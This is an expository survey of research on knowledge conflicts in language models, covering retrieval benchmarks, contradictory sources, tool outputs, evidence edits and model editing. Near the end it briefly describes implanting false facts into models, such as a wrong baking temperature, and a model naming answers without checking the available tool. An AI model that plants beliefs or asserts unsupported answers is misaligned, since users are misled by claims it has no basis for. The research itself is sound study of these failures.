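Kortukov and colleagues used real passages, but every one contained the right answer, which search results don't always do. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) took 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites, searched the web for evidence and had people label it. The resulting dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. About half of the evidence didn't clearly support or contradict the claim, or wasn't enough to settle it. Tests that use swapped passages never include such evidence.

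Conflicts with memory were also less common in DRUID. Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with 58% of the supporting evidence there, compared with 97% in CounterFact, a dataset made from templates. The paper describes conflicts as rare in retrieved text, but 58% is too high to call rare.

To compare datasets, Hagström and colleagues measured how far evidence moves a model's verdict on a claim, which can be "true", "false" or "none". For each verdict t, they take the change in its probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

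Δ(t) = [P(t | claim, evidence) − P(t | claim)] / [1 − P(t | claim)] if the probability rises

Δ(t) = [P(t | claim, evidence) − P(t | claim)] / P(t | claim) if it falls

The score is the average of the three changes, after reversing the sign for the two verdicts the evidence opposes. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.5, "false" 0.3 and "none" 0.2, and evidence against the claim changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The changes are −0.6, 0.57 and −0.5, so the score is (0.6 + 0.57 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.56. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence.

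On the synthetic datasets, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B moved strongly toward evidence that supported a claim and often moved away from evidence that refuted it. On DRUID, they rarely moved away from refuting evidence and moved less toward supporting evidence. The synthetic datasets had exaggerated both compliance and stubbornness. Movement away from the evidence was strongest on ConflictQA, which comes from Xie and colleagues' study. Passages that persuaded nearly all the models in that study had the opposite effect on Llama and Pythia, so the effect of even fluent fabricated passages depends on the model and task.

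No single property of a real passage predicted its influence well either. Its similarity to the claim and its references to outside sources correlated only weakly with the score. Passages from fact-checking sites were somewhat more persuasive when they refuted a claim, perhaps because they address the claim directly and give several arguments. Both models are small and old, so DRUID's scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But the warning about method still applies to *Three Regimes*, whose one-sentence documents look even less like search results than Xie and colleagues' paragraphs do.

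### How the two sources compete inside a model

An attention head is a small component of a language model that carries information from earlier words to the position the model is processing. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) explains knowledge conflicts as a competition between two kinds of head in GPT-2 XL and similar models. Memory heads supply what the model learned in training, and context heads supply information from the passage it was given. If each head does only one of these jobs, switching off the memory heads should make the model follow the passage, and switching off the context heads should make it rely on memory.

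When GPT-2 XL was given one sentence that supported its memory and one that contradicted it, it gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. It copied that answer from the supporting sentence, rather than recalling it from the subject's name as it did when only the contradicting sentence was present. This mechanism would produce both Kortukov and colleagues' result and some of Xie and colleagues' results, since memory only has to select a string that is already in the prompt.

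In newer models, however, including the earlier answer in the prompt isn't enough to make the model resist a false sentence. When Jeripity Venkata's prompt quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer back to it, the model still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. It did so less often only when the answer appeared as a separate turn and the user said that a new source disagreed.

The clean division between heads has not held up either. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off heads in Gemma 2B one at a time. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer after a swapped-entity conflict, then repeated the test with coherent false paragraphs. Removing two of the four then had the opposite effect. For one of these two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 after a swap but lowered it by 0.17 after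 a coherent paragraph. Fouilhé and colleagues, discussing this work, conclude that changing a single head is an unreliable way to steer a model toward either source.

With coherent paragraphs, Gemma gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Adjusting the three most effective components together raised this only to 0.24, and adjusting ten lowered it to 0.14, probably because changes in early layers alter what later components do. The researchers' own method runs the model twice, recording the output of a few consistently helpful heads on the first run and adding a scaled copy of it on the second. With this method, several small models returned to the remembered answer in most cases, even after a persuasive false paragraph.

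The remembered fact was still available inside these models after they had followed the document, which matters when interpreting a changed answer. The results also suggest that swaps and fluent forgeries engage a model's components differently, so differences in how researchers count answers don't fully explain the conflict between the behavioural studies.

### What a context-following rate measures

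The evidence suggests that current models usually defer to a short, plausible statement when nothing else in the prompt contradicts it, but not that they defer in general. In the RAG-Stress tests, GPT-5.6 gave the edited answer only about a fifth of the time on questions it could already answer correctly. One study can therefore find a high rate of deference and another a low rate, and both can be accurate.

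Whether a model should defer to a document depends on what the user wants and where the document came from. A model shouldn't change its mind about who directed a famous film because of one unsourced sentence, but it can reasonably use that sentence to complete a reading exercise. Apart from the warning about errors, the prompts in *Three Regimes* gave the model no reason to trust or distrust the source, so we can't tell from the 99.1% whether Claude weighs evidence badly.

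A context-following rate measures only how often a particular kind of passage changes the answer under a particular prompt. A model that follows the passage may not treat it as true, may retain what it learned in training, and may respond differently to a page from a search engine.

An experiment that varied one factor at a time would resolve the remaining disagreements. It would use questions that each model answers consistently without evidence, half of them correctly. Each question would have a swapped passage and a fluent one, equal in length and in mentions of the new answer. If models still adopted the new answer more often from fluent passages, the likely reason would be coherence; if the gap closed, it would be repetition. Each passage would appear alone, with the old answer added as unrelated text, and after the model's own earlier turn, with the same introductory wording each time.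 If the earlier turn had a larger effect than the unrelated text, the difference would be due to commitment. Comparing questions the model had answered correctly with those it had answered incorrectly would show how much of Kortukov and colleagues' low rate comes from weak memories. Attributing the same passage to a good source and a poor one would show whether a document's source affects how readily a model follows it.

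## When sources contradict each other

A search often returns documents that disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 25% of questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. A model with divided evidence can choose the better source, report the disagreement or decline to answer, and tests differ in which of these they reward.

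In one test from *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. They gave the model an entry from a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, along with a longer passage. The entry correctly listed New York City as the place where the speaker, Richard Nixon, died, but the passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o answered "Los Angeles, New York City". The table compares that answer with four other possible answers.

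| Response | Choose the better source | Report the disagreement | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Los Angeles | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Los Angeles, New York City | Fail | Pass, if naming both is enough | Fail |
| The sources disagree, so I can't say | Fail | Pass, if naming both isn't required | Pass |
| Probably New York City, but one passage gives Los Angeles | Pass | Pass | Fail |

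Zhao and colleagues want the correct answer alone, so GPT-4o's response isn't an exact match. They also report F1, which gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the given answers that are right (here 1/2), with recall, the share of the right answers that the model gave (here 1):

F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3

Deswal's EviScope, by contrast, requires the model to report every such conflict. The last response in the table would probably help a user most, but it would fail a test that gives credit only for declining to answer.

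### Three reasons for disagreement

The best response depends partly on why the sources disagree. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish conflicts caused by misinformation, by facts that change over time, and by names or words with more than one meaning. They took 2.9 million claims from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and created conflicting versions. They then used Llama 3 70B to write evidence for the claims in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. The dataset contains 7.5 million pairs of claims and evidence and 553,117 multiple-choice questions.

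One question is which award Anne Hathaway received, and the original evidence describes an Emmy. In the misinformation version, a news story reports that she won a Hugo Award for a science fiction novel. The temporal version dates this award to 2033, and the semantic version is about a different Anne Hathaway, a writer who won it. A careful reader would reject the news story in the first version, mention the award's date in the second, and ask which Hathaway the user meant in the third. The benchmark can't reward these different responses, because the only options are the original answer, the substitute and two unrelated awards.

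Su and colleagues tested twelve models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the models saw only the conflicting evidence, they usually abandoned the original answer. Llama 2 70B's memorization ratio was 9.5% for misinformation, 7.8% for temporal conflicts and 3.7% for semantic ones. Su and colleagues conclude that subtle conflicts confuse models more than plain errors do. But if the only passage in the prompt is about a writer called Anne Hathaway, the question is probably about her, so "Hugo Award" is a sensible answer.

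For facts that change over time, the choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two studies that disagreed about whether supplied text can resolve conflicts over such facts. DYNAMICQA measured how far the text shifted the probabilities of a model's answers and found that time-varying facts were more resistant. MULAN counted how often the memorised answer changed and reached the opposite conclusion. Both results could be right, because a large shift in the probabilities can leave the answer unchanged, while a tiny shift can change it if two answers are almost equally likely.

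### Reading many passages

Early work on divided evidence used models trained for question answering. The main model in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* reads up to 100 retrieved passages together. When the researchers replaced the answer in every passage, a version trained on 100 passages gave the memorised answer 2.4% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 10.1% for a version trained on one. The first version had probably learned to rely on its passages, because at least one passage in the larger sets contained the answer for 88.7% of questions, compared with 48.5% for single passages. The number of passages at test time doesn't explain the difference, since the same version gave the memorised answer 1.1% of the time when it saw a single passage.

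The model gave the original answer much more often when the passages disagreed. After the researchers replaced that answer in a random half of the passages that mentioned it, the model gave the original 52% of the time and the replacement 25%. They attribute this preference to the model's memory, but the replacement names also fitted their passages less well. The model favoured the original less when the alternative was more realistic, so the quality of the edits probably mattered too.

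The researchers also edited passages so that they no longer supported the answer. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "won" in "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "did not win" or "might win". Even when they edited every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time after "did not" and 84% after "might". It seems to have treated a date in the right kind of sentence as support, whatever the sentence meant. But the model hadn't been trained to decline to answer, and the edited passages didn't offer a better date.

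The researchers trained a separate classifier on passages with replaced names to teach a system when to decline to answer. The classifier was 98.6% accurate on new conflicts of this kind, but only 13.6% accurate when the conflict came from two valid readings of the question. A test that uses only replaced names can therefore greatly overstate how well a system recognises conflict.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argued that models should let the user choose between conflicting answers. They tested whether models could detect a conflict, locate it and give both answers. To create conflicts, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write about 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects, then replaced a name, date or other entity in each text. These conflicts were between a passage and the model's memory, but the same standard could apply when two documents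 conflict.

When asked directly whether an altered text conflicted with what it knew, GPT-3.5 detected 14% of the conflicts. This rose to 64% when it reasoned step by step, and it almost never reported a conflict that wasn't there. Deciding whether the conflict affected a particular question was harder, and the best prompt reached an F1 of 0.62. The third task was to answer once from the passage and once from the model's own knowledge. GPT-3.5 got both answers right 3% of the time with a plain prompt and 57% with more detailed instructions. With the plain prompt it usually gave only one answer, so the detailed instructions probably helped partly by making the task clearer.

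### Measuring disagreement in a longer answer

A report on a contested subject makes many claims, and it may acknowledge disagreement about some of them but not others. Liu and colleagues' method first has a language model split the report into separate claims and compare each one with every document. Each document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. If D⁺ is the set of supporting documents and D⁻ the set of contradicting ones, the two scores are:

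CS-C = share of claims for which both D⁺ and D⁻ contain at least one document

CS-R = average over claims of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Some older measures combine all the documents, so a claim counts as supported if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. In the new method, a document that supports only part of a claim also counts as support, which is meant to reward qualified statements. Of the two Nixon sources, one supports the correct answer, "Nixon died in New York City," and the other contradicts it, so the answer has a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.5. Lower scores are better, so it does worse than "The sources give New York City or Los Angeles," which leaves the question open but scores zero on both measures because each source partly supports it.

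Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets to test whether the method finds conflicts. It has 2,293 examples, 1,280 of which contain a conflict, and covers false passages, ambiguous questions and differences of opinion. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93.5% of the examples correctly. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to wrong or outdated labels in the source datasets.

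They then had three models write three-paragraph reports using web passages that disagreed on 100 contested questions. Even without instructions to hedge, about half of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. The CS-C was 0.51 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered both GPT-5.4 scores by about 0.01 and raised Qwen3's to 0.56.

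This may reflect the scoring more than the reports. Liu and colleagues suspect that the instructions produced pairs of sentences such as "A reports X" and "B reports Y", which the method may count as two one-sided claims. If so, the score penalises a model for doing what Wang and colleagues recommend. A report can also score zero by leaving out everything contested, so a low score alone doesn't show that the report describes the disagreement.

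The method was more useful for correcting answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was shown the conflicts detected in its first response and answered again. Among the questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged it to consider the evidence carefully.

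The method gives every document the same weight, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a law. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing as illegal. Asking gpt-oss-20b to judge how trustworthy the documents were before it answered again raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

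### When the evidence can't settle the question

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, ConflictQA, shares its name with the dataset from Xie and colleagues' study but is a different test. It has 802 simple questions that either source could answer and 430 that require facts from both a knowledge graph and a text. GPT-4o created plausible false answers and either put them in database entries or wrote encyclopedia-style passages around them. The prompt warned models that the evidence might conflict, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of presentation. These are the exact-match rates of five of the twelve models on the simple questions:

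| Model | No conflict | False database entry | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 32.7% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |

All twelve models did worse on these questions when the database entry was false than when the passage was, so they seem to rely more on short, explicit entries. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models fail to identify reliable evidence. But the prompt didn't indicate which source was more reliable, and the false answers were deliberately plausible, so a model would mostly have to use what it learned in training. The test therefore partly measures that knowledge and how readily the model uses it.

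The results of the researchers' remedy are consistent with this explanation. They had models list and explain every candidate answer, then choose one. GPT-4o's exact-match rate rose from 32.7% to 43.1% when the database entry was false, but fell from 46.6% to 41.9% when the passage was false. Three of the other five models tested this way also ended up with nearly equal scores in the two conditions. The method seems to have reduced these models' preference for database entries without making them much better at telling which source was right.

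Step-by-step reasoning helped eleven of the twelve models when the database entry was false, but had mixed results when the passage was false. In the Nixon case, reasoning led GPT-4o to drop New York City and answer only "Los Angeles", because the passage was more detailed. In the earlier tests of Bayesian updating, written reasoning helped most clearly when the prompt supplied the probabilities. In this test the model had to judge the sources itself, and detail was a poor guide to which one was correct.

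### What makes one source win

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this using real web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Two models labelled each page's position, and the researchers kept only pages on which they agreed. They then gave the model under test one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and repeated this with different opponents and in both orders. A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of these contests in which the model gives the paragraph's answer:

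WR(p, q) = (number of contests in which the answer matches p) / (number of contests involving p)

The version of the dataset used for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. A paragraph's relevance to the question affected its win rate much more than its style did. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references, had little effect or made a paragraph less convincing. When models rated how convincing single paragraphs were on a scale from 1 to 5, the ratings hardly predicted which paragraphs would win, so such ratings are a poor substitute for the contests.

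These models date from 2023 and were prompted to use only the supplied text. Wan and colleagues also left out addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the study tests the effect of authoritative-looking text more than the effect of a source's reputation. Other models, from 2024, did see publication dates, and their answers mostly agreed with the newer page but didn't favour more reliable sources. Later work by Hagström and colleagues on real fact-checking evidence suggests that relevance doesn't reliably predict a passage's influence either, since similarity to the claim correlated only weakly with influence.

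The order of the sources can strongly affect a model's answers. When Su and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B one passage that supported its memory and one that contradicted it, its memorization ratio was 39% in one order and 93% in the other. In Zhao and colleagues' test with false database entries, order changed Qwen3-8B's F1 by 19.7 percentage points, GPT-5.1's by 4.8 and o3-mini's by 0.7. Because the effect varies so much between models, a tester should try both orders with each model to avoid mistaking a preference for position for a preference for one of the sources.

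A model doesn't always give the answer that most of the passages support. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, about 17 of the 100 passages for a question in Natural Questions contained the original answer. When the researchers replaced that answer in all but the passage the model attended to most, the model still gave the original answer 41% of the time and the replacement 33%. The preference for passages that match memory may have contributed to this result. Counting passages would be a poor method if many were copies of each other, but relying on one or two prominent passages doesn't solve that problem.

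### When a tool contradicts the model

A tool's output can contradict an answer that a model has already reached from an image or a calculation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToolGate* with Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that can examine pictures and call tools such as object detectors. They chose pictures that contained a particular object and replaced the detector's output with a line of text. The model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible when the line reported the object, but 0.142 for the same picture when the line reported that there was no such object. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradicted the picture raised the lower probability only to 0.461.

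Ordinary tool errors led the model to a wrong answer less often. In 309 cases where the model had the right answer and a tool then returned something wrong, it switched to a wrong answer 43 times, or 14%. This figure is rough because another model judged the tool results, and two runs of that model disagreed on 35% of the cases. An ordinary error may also concern a detail that doesn't affect the answer, whereas the inserted line denied exactly what the question was about.

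Models can also trust tools too little. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied language models that solve math problems by writing and running Python code. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. A model reasoned its way to 18, ran code that returned the correct answer, 17, and still answered 18. For each of four models on each of four problem sets, the model had ignored a correct tool result in at least 15% of its wrong answers. This figure leaves out cases where a model accepted a correct result and so answered correctly, so it doesn't show that models usually ignore tools.

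The model also writes the code itself, so it may have a good reason to doubt the result. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how confident the model was while writing it:

C = [max p(c₁) × max p(c₂) × … × max p(cₙ)]^(1/n)

Here max p(cᵢ) is the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate for the i-th piece of code. If C is above a chosen threshold, a prompt tells the model to accept the result, and otherwise to reconsider its reasoning and the code. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. This is probably better than a general instruction to trust or distrust tools, because it depends on the particular result. But a model can be confident about code that solves the wrong problem.

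### Scoring without an agreed answer

The tool tests are easy to score because the object is in the picture and the curve has a nearest point. But Wan and colleagues also asked whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, and a tester can't mark either answer correct. The tester can still decide in advance what a good response should contain. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) labels each conflict case with the competing claims and whether a responsible model should answer directly, explain the disagreement or abstain. This is fairer than applying one rule to every question, if experts broadly agree on the labels.

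A model shouldn't abstain by default when sources disagree. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) prompts the model not to abstain because of disagreement alone if it can still give a well-supported answer that acknowledges the conflict. For aspartame, such an answer might explain that an observational study found a link with cancer but that this kind of study can't show that aspartame was the cause. A grader could check separately whether the response represents each side accurately, attributes claims to the right sources and gives each source suitable weight. Without the check on weight, a model could score well even if it presented a careful review and an advertisement as equally reliable.

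A researcher could test how a model weighs sources by attributing one of two opposing statements to a review and the other to an advertisement, then swapping the sources without changing the statements. The model's answer should move toward whichever statement the review supports, and the researcher can check this without knowing which statement is true. The documents would have to give their authors, dates and methods, or the model would have no basis for changing its answer.

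Graders can also reward answers for looking balanced. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that adds notes about conflicts to its answers. When the researchers removed these notes and had the model judge grade the answers again, correctness fell by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The system had led its competitors by 5.3 to 6.1 points, so a substantial part of that lead may have come from the judge scoring structured text higher. Grading plain versions of all the answers would reduce this bias, as long as the plain versions still explain the disagreement.

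## Separating the meaning of evidence from its surface

A model can respond to the form of evidence, much as a grader can give higher marks to well-structured text. When a tester edits a passage and the model's answer changes, the cause may be the new meaning, the new wording, or just the added text. To tell these apart, the tester has to add conditions that each rule out one explanation.

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it

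The bridge example included a reworded passage as a control because wording alone can change an answer. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making small changes to text, reworded multiple-choice questions with slips that a real user might make. Some correct answers became wrong, although a separate model rated the questions as unchanged in meaning. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty answers on every model, but each model's overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged because new errors and lucky corrections cancelled out. A tester should therefore count changed answers instead of comparing accuracy before and after.

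A model's internal representations also respond to surface wording. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites that kept the meaning shifted these representations strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed it. A large internal shift after an edit is therefore poor evidence that the model registered a change in meaning.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of edit to test an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B. The agent searches a fixed set of passages, reads them, checks whether they support a claim and gives an answer with citations. The paper's training method, PCCC-RL, does not use the edits. It returns to a saved point in an episode, runs both the agent's chosen action and an alternative, and credits the chosen action with the difference in the final score.

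The test used six families of edit, each with 300 pairs of original and edited evidence. Eight trained copies of the agent answered every pair, giving 2,400 results per family. After a paraphrase or an irrelevant insertion, the agent had to give the same supported answer to both versions. After a deletion, it had to find another supported way to reach an answer or report that the evidence was insufficient. For the other three families, both the answer and the citation had to reflect the change. The table compares PCCC-RL with a baseline that learned from completed episodes without replaying any decisions.

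| Edit | Example of the change | Right response | Baseline | PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same fact in other words | Keep the answer | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Irrelevant insertion | An unrelated fact added | Keep the answer | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| Deletion | The founder's birthplace removed | Decline or find another route | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Relation | "Founded" becomes "funded" | Change the answer | 58.8% | 69.4% |
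| Scope | "None passed" becomes "not all passed" | Change the answer | 50.6% | 62.3% |
| Value | An opening moves from December 2019 to January 2020 | Change the answer | 61.0% | 71.0% |

An agent that answered the originals correctly and then never changed its answers would score 100% in the first two rows and close to zero in the others, so high scores for keeping an answer mean little by themselves. The paraphrase row is still a useful baseline, because an agent that fails on 8% of paraphrases will probably lose some answers after any edit. PCCC-RL failed on 25% to 38% of the edits that changed the meaning, far too many for wording alone to explain. The researchers scored each family separately, so the results don't show how often the agent handled both kinds of edit to the same passage.

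The relation edits are especially hard to pass by matching words. In one, the original text says that Nila Voss founded an observatory and that Tomas Reed later became its director. In the edited text, Voss funded the observatory and Reed founded it. Both names appear in both versions, so the agent has to read what each person did. PCCC-RL changed its answer and citation to Reed, while an agent trained another way still answered Voss.

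PCCC-RL had the most trouble with the scope edits. In one case, the agents read that not all of six sensors passed calibration and were asked whether none had passed. The sentence establishes that at least one sensor failed, but not whether any passed. The comparison agent answered that none had passed, as though the text still read "none". PCCC-RL answered, "No. Some sensors passed." This is also wrong, because the agent noticed the change but concluded too much from it. A tester who only checked whether the answer had changed would have counted it as a success. Meng and colleagues point out that the training reward did not directly teach this kind of inference. In ordinary conversation, "not all passed" suggests that some did, so PCCC-RL's error seems much less serious than repeating the old answer.

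The deletion example is less convincing. After the researchers removed the passage that gave a founder's birthplace as Bellhaven, the comparison agent still answered "Bellhaven". The town appears to be invented, and no remaining passage mentions it, so it is unclear where the agent got the name.

### Messages that carry no information

A model may also change its answer because the prompt contains new text, whatever that text says. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a true statement to a factual question lowered every model's accuracy, and so did adding the model's own earlier answer. Adding a false statement lowered accuracy more, from 79.4% to 22.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the other two conditions, a tester would attribute that whole drop to what the false statement said.

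Extra text doesn't always have this effect. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) asked models to choose between two patients, then added either that one had an odd case number and the other an even one, or that there was no further clinical information. Neither addition shifted any model's choices systematically. However, an average shift near zero can hide individual changes in opposite directions, as it did with the confusable words.

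Researchers can also compare a message that only applies pressure with one that supplies evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) contrasts "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" with a reference note about the question. But the two messages also differ in length, format and tone, any of which could explain a difference in the model's responses.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, matched the messages much more closely. Each task gave Qwen3-32B a table of five candidates and asked it to name the one that qualified, if the information established that exactly one did. A relevant field read "NOT_SUPPLIED", which the instructions defined as unknown, not false. The model could make one tool call to look up the value. In 33 of 512 first responses, it named a candidate without checking.

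A program identified these unsupported claims without using the correct answer. It tried every permitted value in the missing field, and if different values led to different answers, the model had no basis for its claim. An unsupported claim can still be true by luck. In an earlier experiment with 64 tasks, the model made 21 such claims, and an accuracy score would have counted 11 of them as successes because they happened to be correct.

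Bronder then continued each of the 33 conversations three times from the same text, with the same random seed. The three tool responses had the same format and length and differed only in a one-character code. The prompt had already explained the codes.

| What the code meant | Claims withdrawn |
|---|---|
| The missing value disqualifies the claim | 33 of 33 |
| The missing value supports the claim | 0 of 33 |
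| No value is available | 0 of 33 |

The last row rules out several explanations for the withdrawals in the first. Receiving another message, seeing a tool response or having a chance to reconsider wasn't enough to make the model withdraw its claim. The model also couldn't have copied its new answer from the tool, since the response contained only a code. In Tran's conversations, by contrast, most corrections followed a message that stated the answer. The model should still have withdrawn all 33 claims in the last row, because the value remained unknown and the claims were unsupported.

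Bronder rotated the meanings of A, B and C between prompts, on a schedule set before the experiment. With a fixed code, the model might have learned to withdraw a claim whenever it saw a particular letter. The model withdrew all 14 claims when A stood for the disqualifying value, all 10 when B did and all 9 when C did, which no fixed reaction to one letter could produce.

Bronder cautions that the result doesn't show an understanding of evidence in general, because the model saw the key to the codes before it answered and only had to look up a letter. Using a key requires some attention to what a symbol means, but much less than judging a newspaper article does. A stronger version of the experiment would assign the meanings only after the model had made its claim, or have the tool explain its result in words. The experiment also tested only whether the model would withdraw a claim, and a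 model that does so readily might still be slow to adopt a new one.

The sample is small and comes from one model on artificial tasks. With 33 successes out of 33, the true rate could still be as low as about 91%. Gemma 4 31B called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, so it made no unsupported claims for Bronder to test.

### Following a changed fact to its consequences

A model can correctly answer a question about an edited passage without applying the change to related questions. If it has incorporated the new fact, its answers to other questions that depend on that fact should change too. These questions are also harder to answer by copying, because their answers often don't appear in the evidence.

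*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark of 1,500 problems that each require about four or five facts. One problem is to find where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born. A model that hasn't learned that Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak will start from the wrong person. The researchers first asked the model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as unknown if the correct answer wasn't the most common one. They then gave the model the whole problem, with and without the facts it lacked.

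To pass, a model had to reach the right answer and also include every required fact in its reasoning, as judged by another model. These are the pass rates for three of the models:

| Model | Wikidata, without facts | With facts | Code, without facts | With facts | Maths, without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 17.4% | 18.3% | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.7% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
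| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 35.9% | 36.8% | 79.3% | 86.4% |

On chains of facts from Wikidata, the Qwen3 models and GPT-4.1 mini improved greatly, while the Llama models hardly used the facts they were given. The large gains call for some caution because the last link in a chain names the answer, although Feng and colleagues describe the supplied facts as intermediate steps. If a model lacked that link, the supplied facts presumably included the answer, and the model could sometimes have copied it.

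Supplying facts made little difference on code and gave only modest gains on maths. The models already knew more of the facts in these subjects, so there was less to change. Knowing how a function works also isn't enough to write a correct program. When o4-mini received the missing facts and reasoned at length, it used all the required facts in 77.0% of the coding problems but passed only 40.6%. The small effects therefore don't mean that the models rejected the new information.

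The researchers also conclude that supplying facts can make performance worse. When they only added the facts to the prompt, the drops were within the margin of error. Some of the larger drops came with longer reasoning and were partly due to how performance was measured. On maths, Qwen3 1.7B's share of correct final answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%, but its pass rate fell from 48.3% to 7.1% because the judge found the required facts in far fewer of its explanations.

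Checking only the final answers would create the opposite problem, because a model can answer correctly without stating the right facts. Without any supplied facts, Llama 3.2 11B answered 32.6% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but included all the necessary facts in only 12.9%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can start from a person who used to fit the question's description and shares the relevant detail with the person who fits it now. A tester can avoid such coincidences by asking about consequences that differ between the old fact and the new one.

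TRACK tests a version of irrelevant insertion by mixing the missing facts for one question with those for up to 499 others. With the extra facts, Qwen3 1.7B's pass rate on the Wikidata questions fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 70.8%. The smaller model could usually use a fact when the prompt contained little else, but it usually failed when it had to find the fact among many others.

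### Edited models that haven't absorbed the edit

Consequences matter even more when researchers change the model instead of its documents. *Model editing* alters a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers usually test whether the model gives that answer, which it could do even if its other claims about the subject stayed the same.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, used each of three editing methods to change 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. They first had the model answer freely, then asked it to choose between the old and new answers.

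| Editing method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

Gu and colleagues call it *surface compliance* when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. The problem was severe with RLEdit and UltraEdit, which left the model choosing the new answer only slightly more often than before. AlphaEdit seems to have avoided the problem on this test. The format may explain part of the difference between what the model writes and what it chooses, because the choice puts the old answer back in the prompt, and Kortukov and colleagues found that mentioning an old answer can make a model return to it.

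AlphaEdit did much worse when Slocum and colleagues tested the consequences of implanted facts in Llama 3.3 70B. One false fact they implanted was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the false temperature in the questions. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply the implanted facts in such tasks.

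Passing such a test shows that a model can use a fact beyond the sentence in which it received it. The model may still not hold the fact firmly, since the prompted models in the same study passed but often abandoned the fact when challenged.

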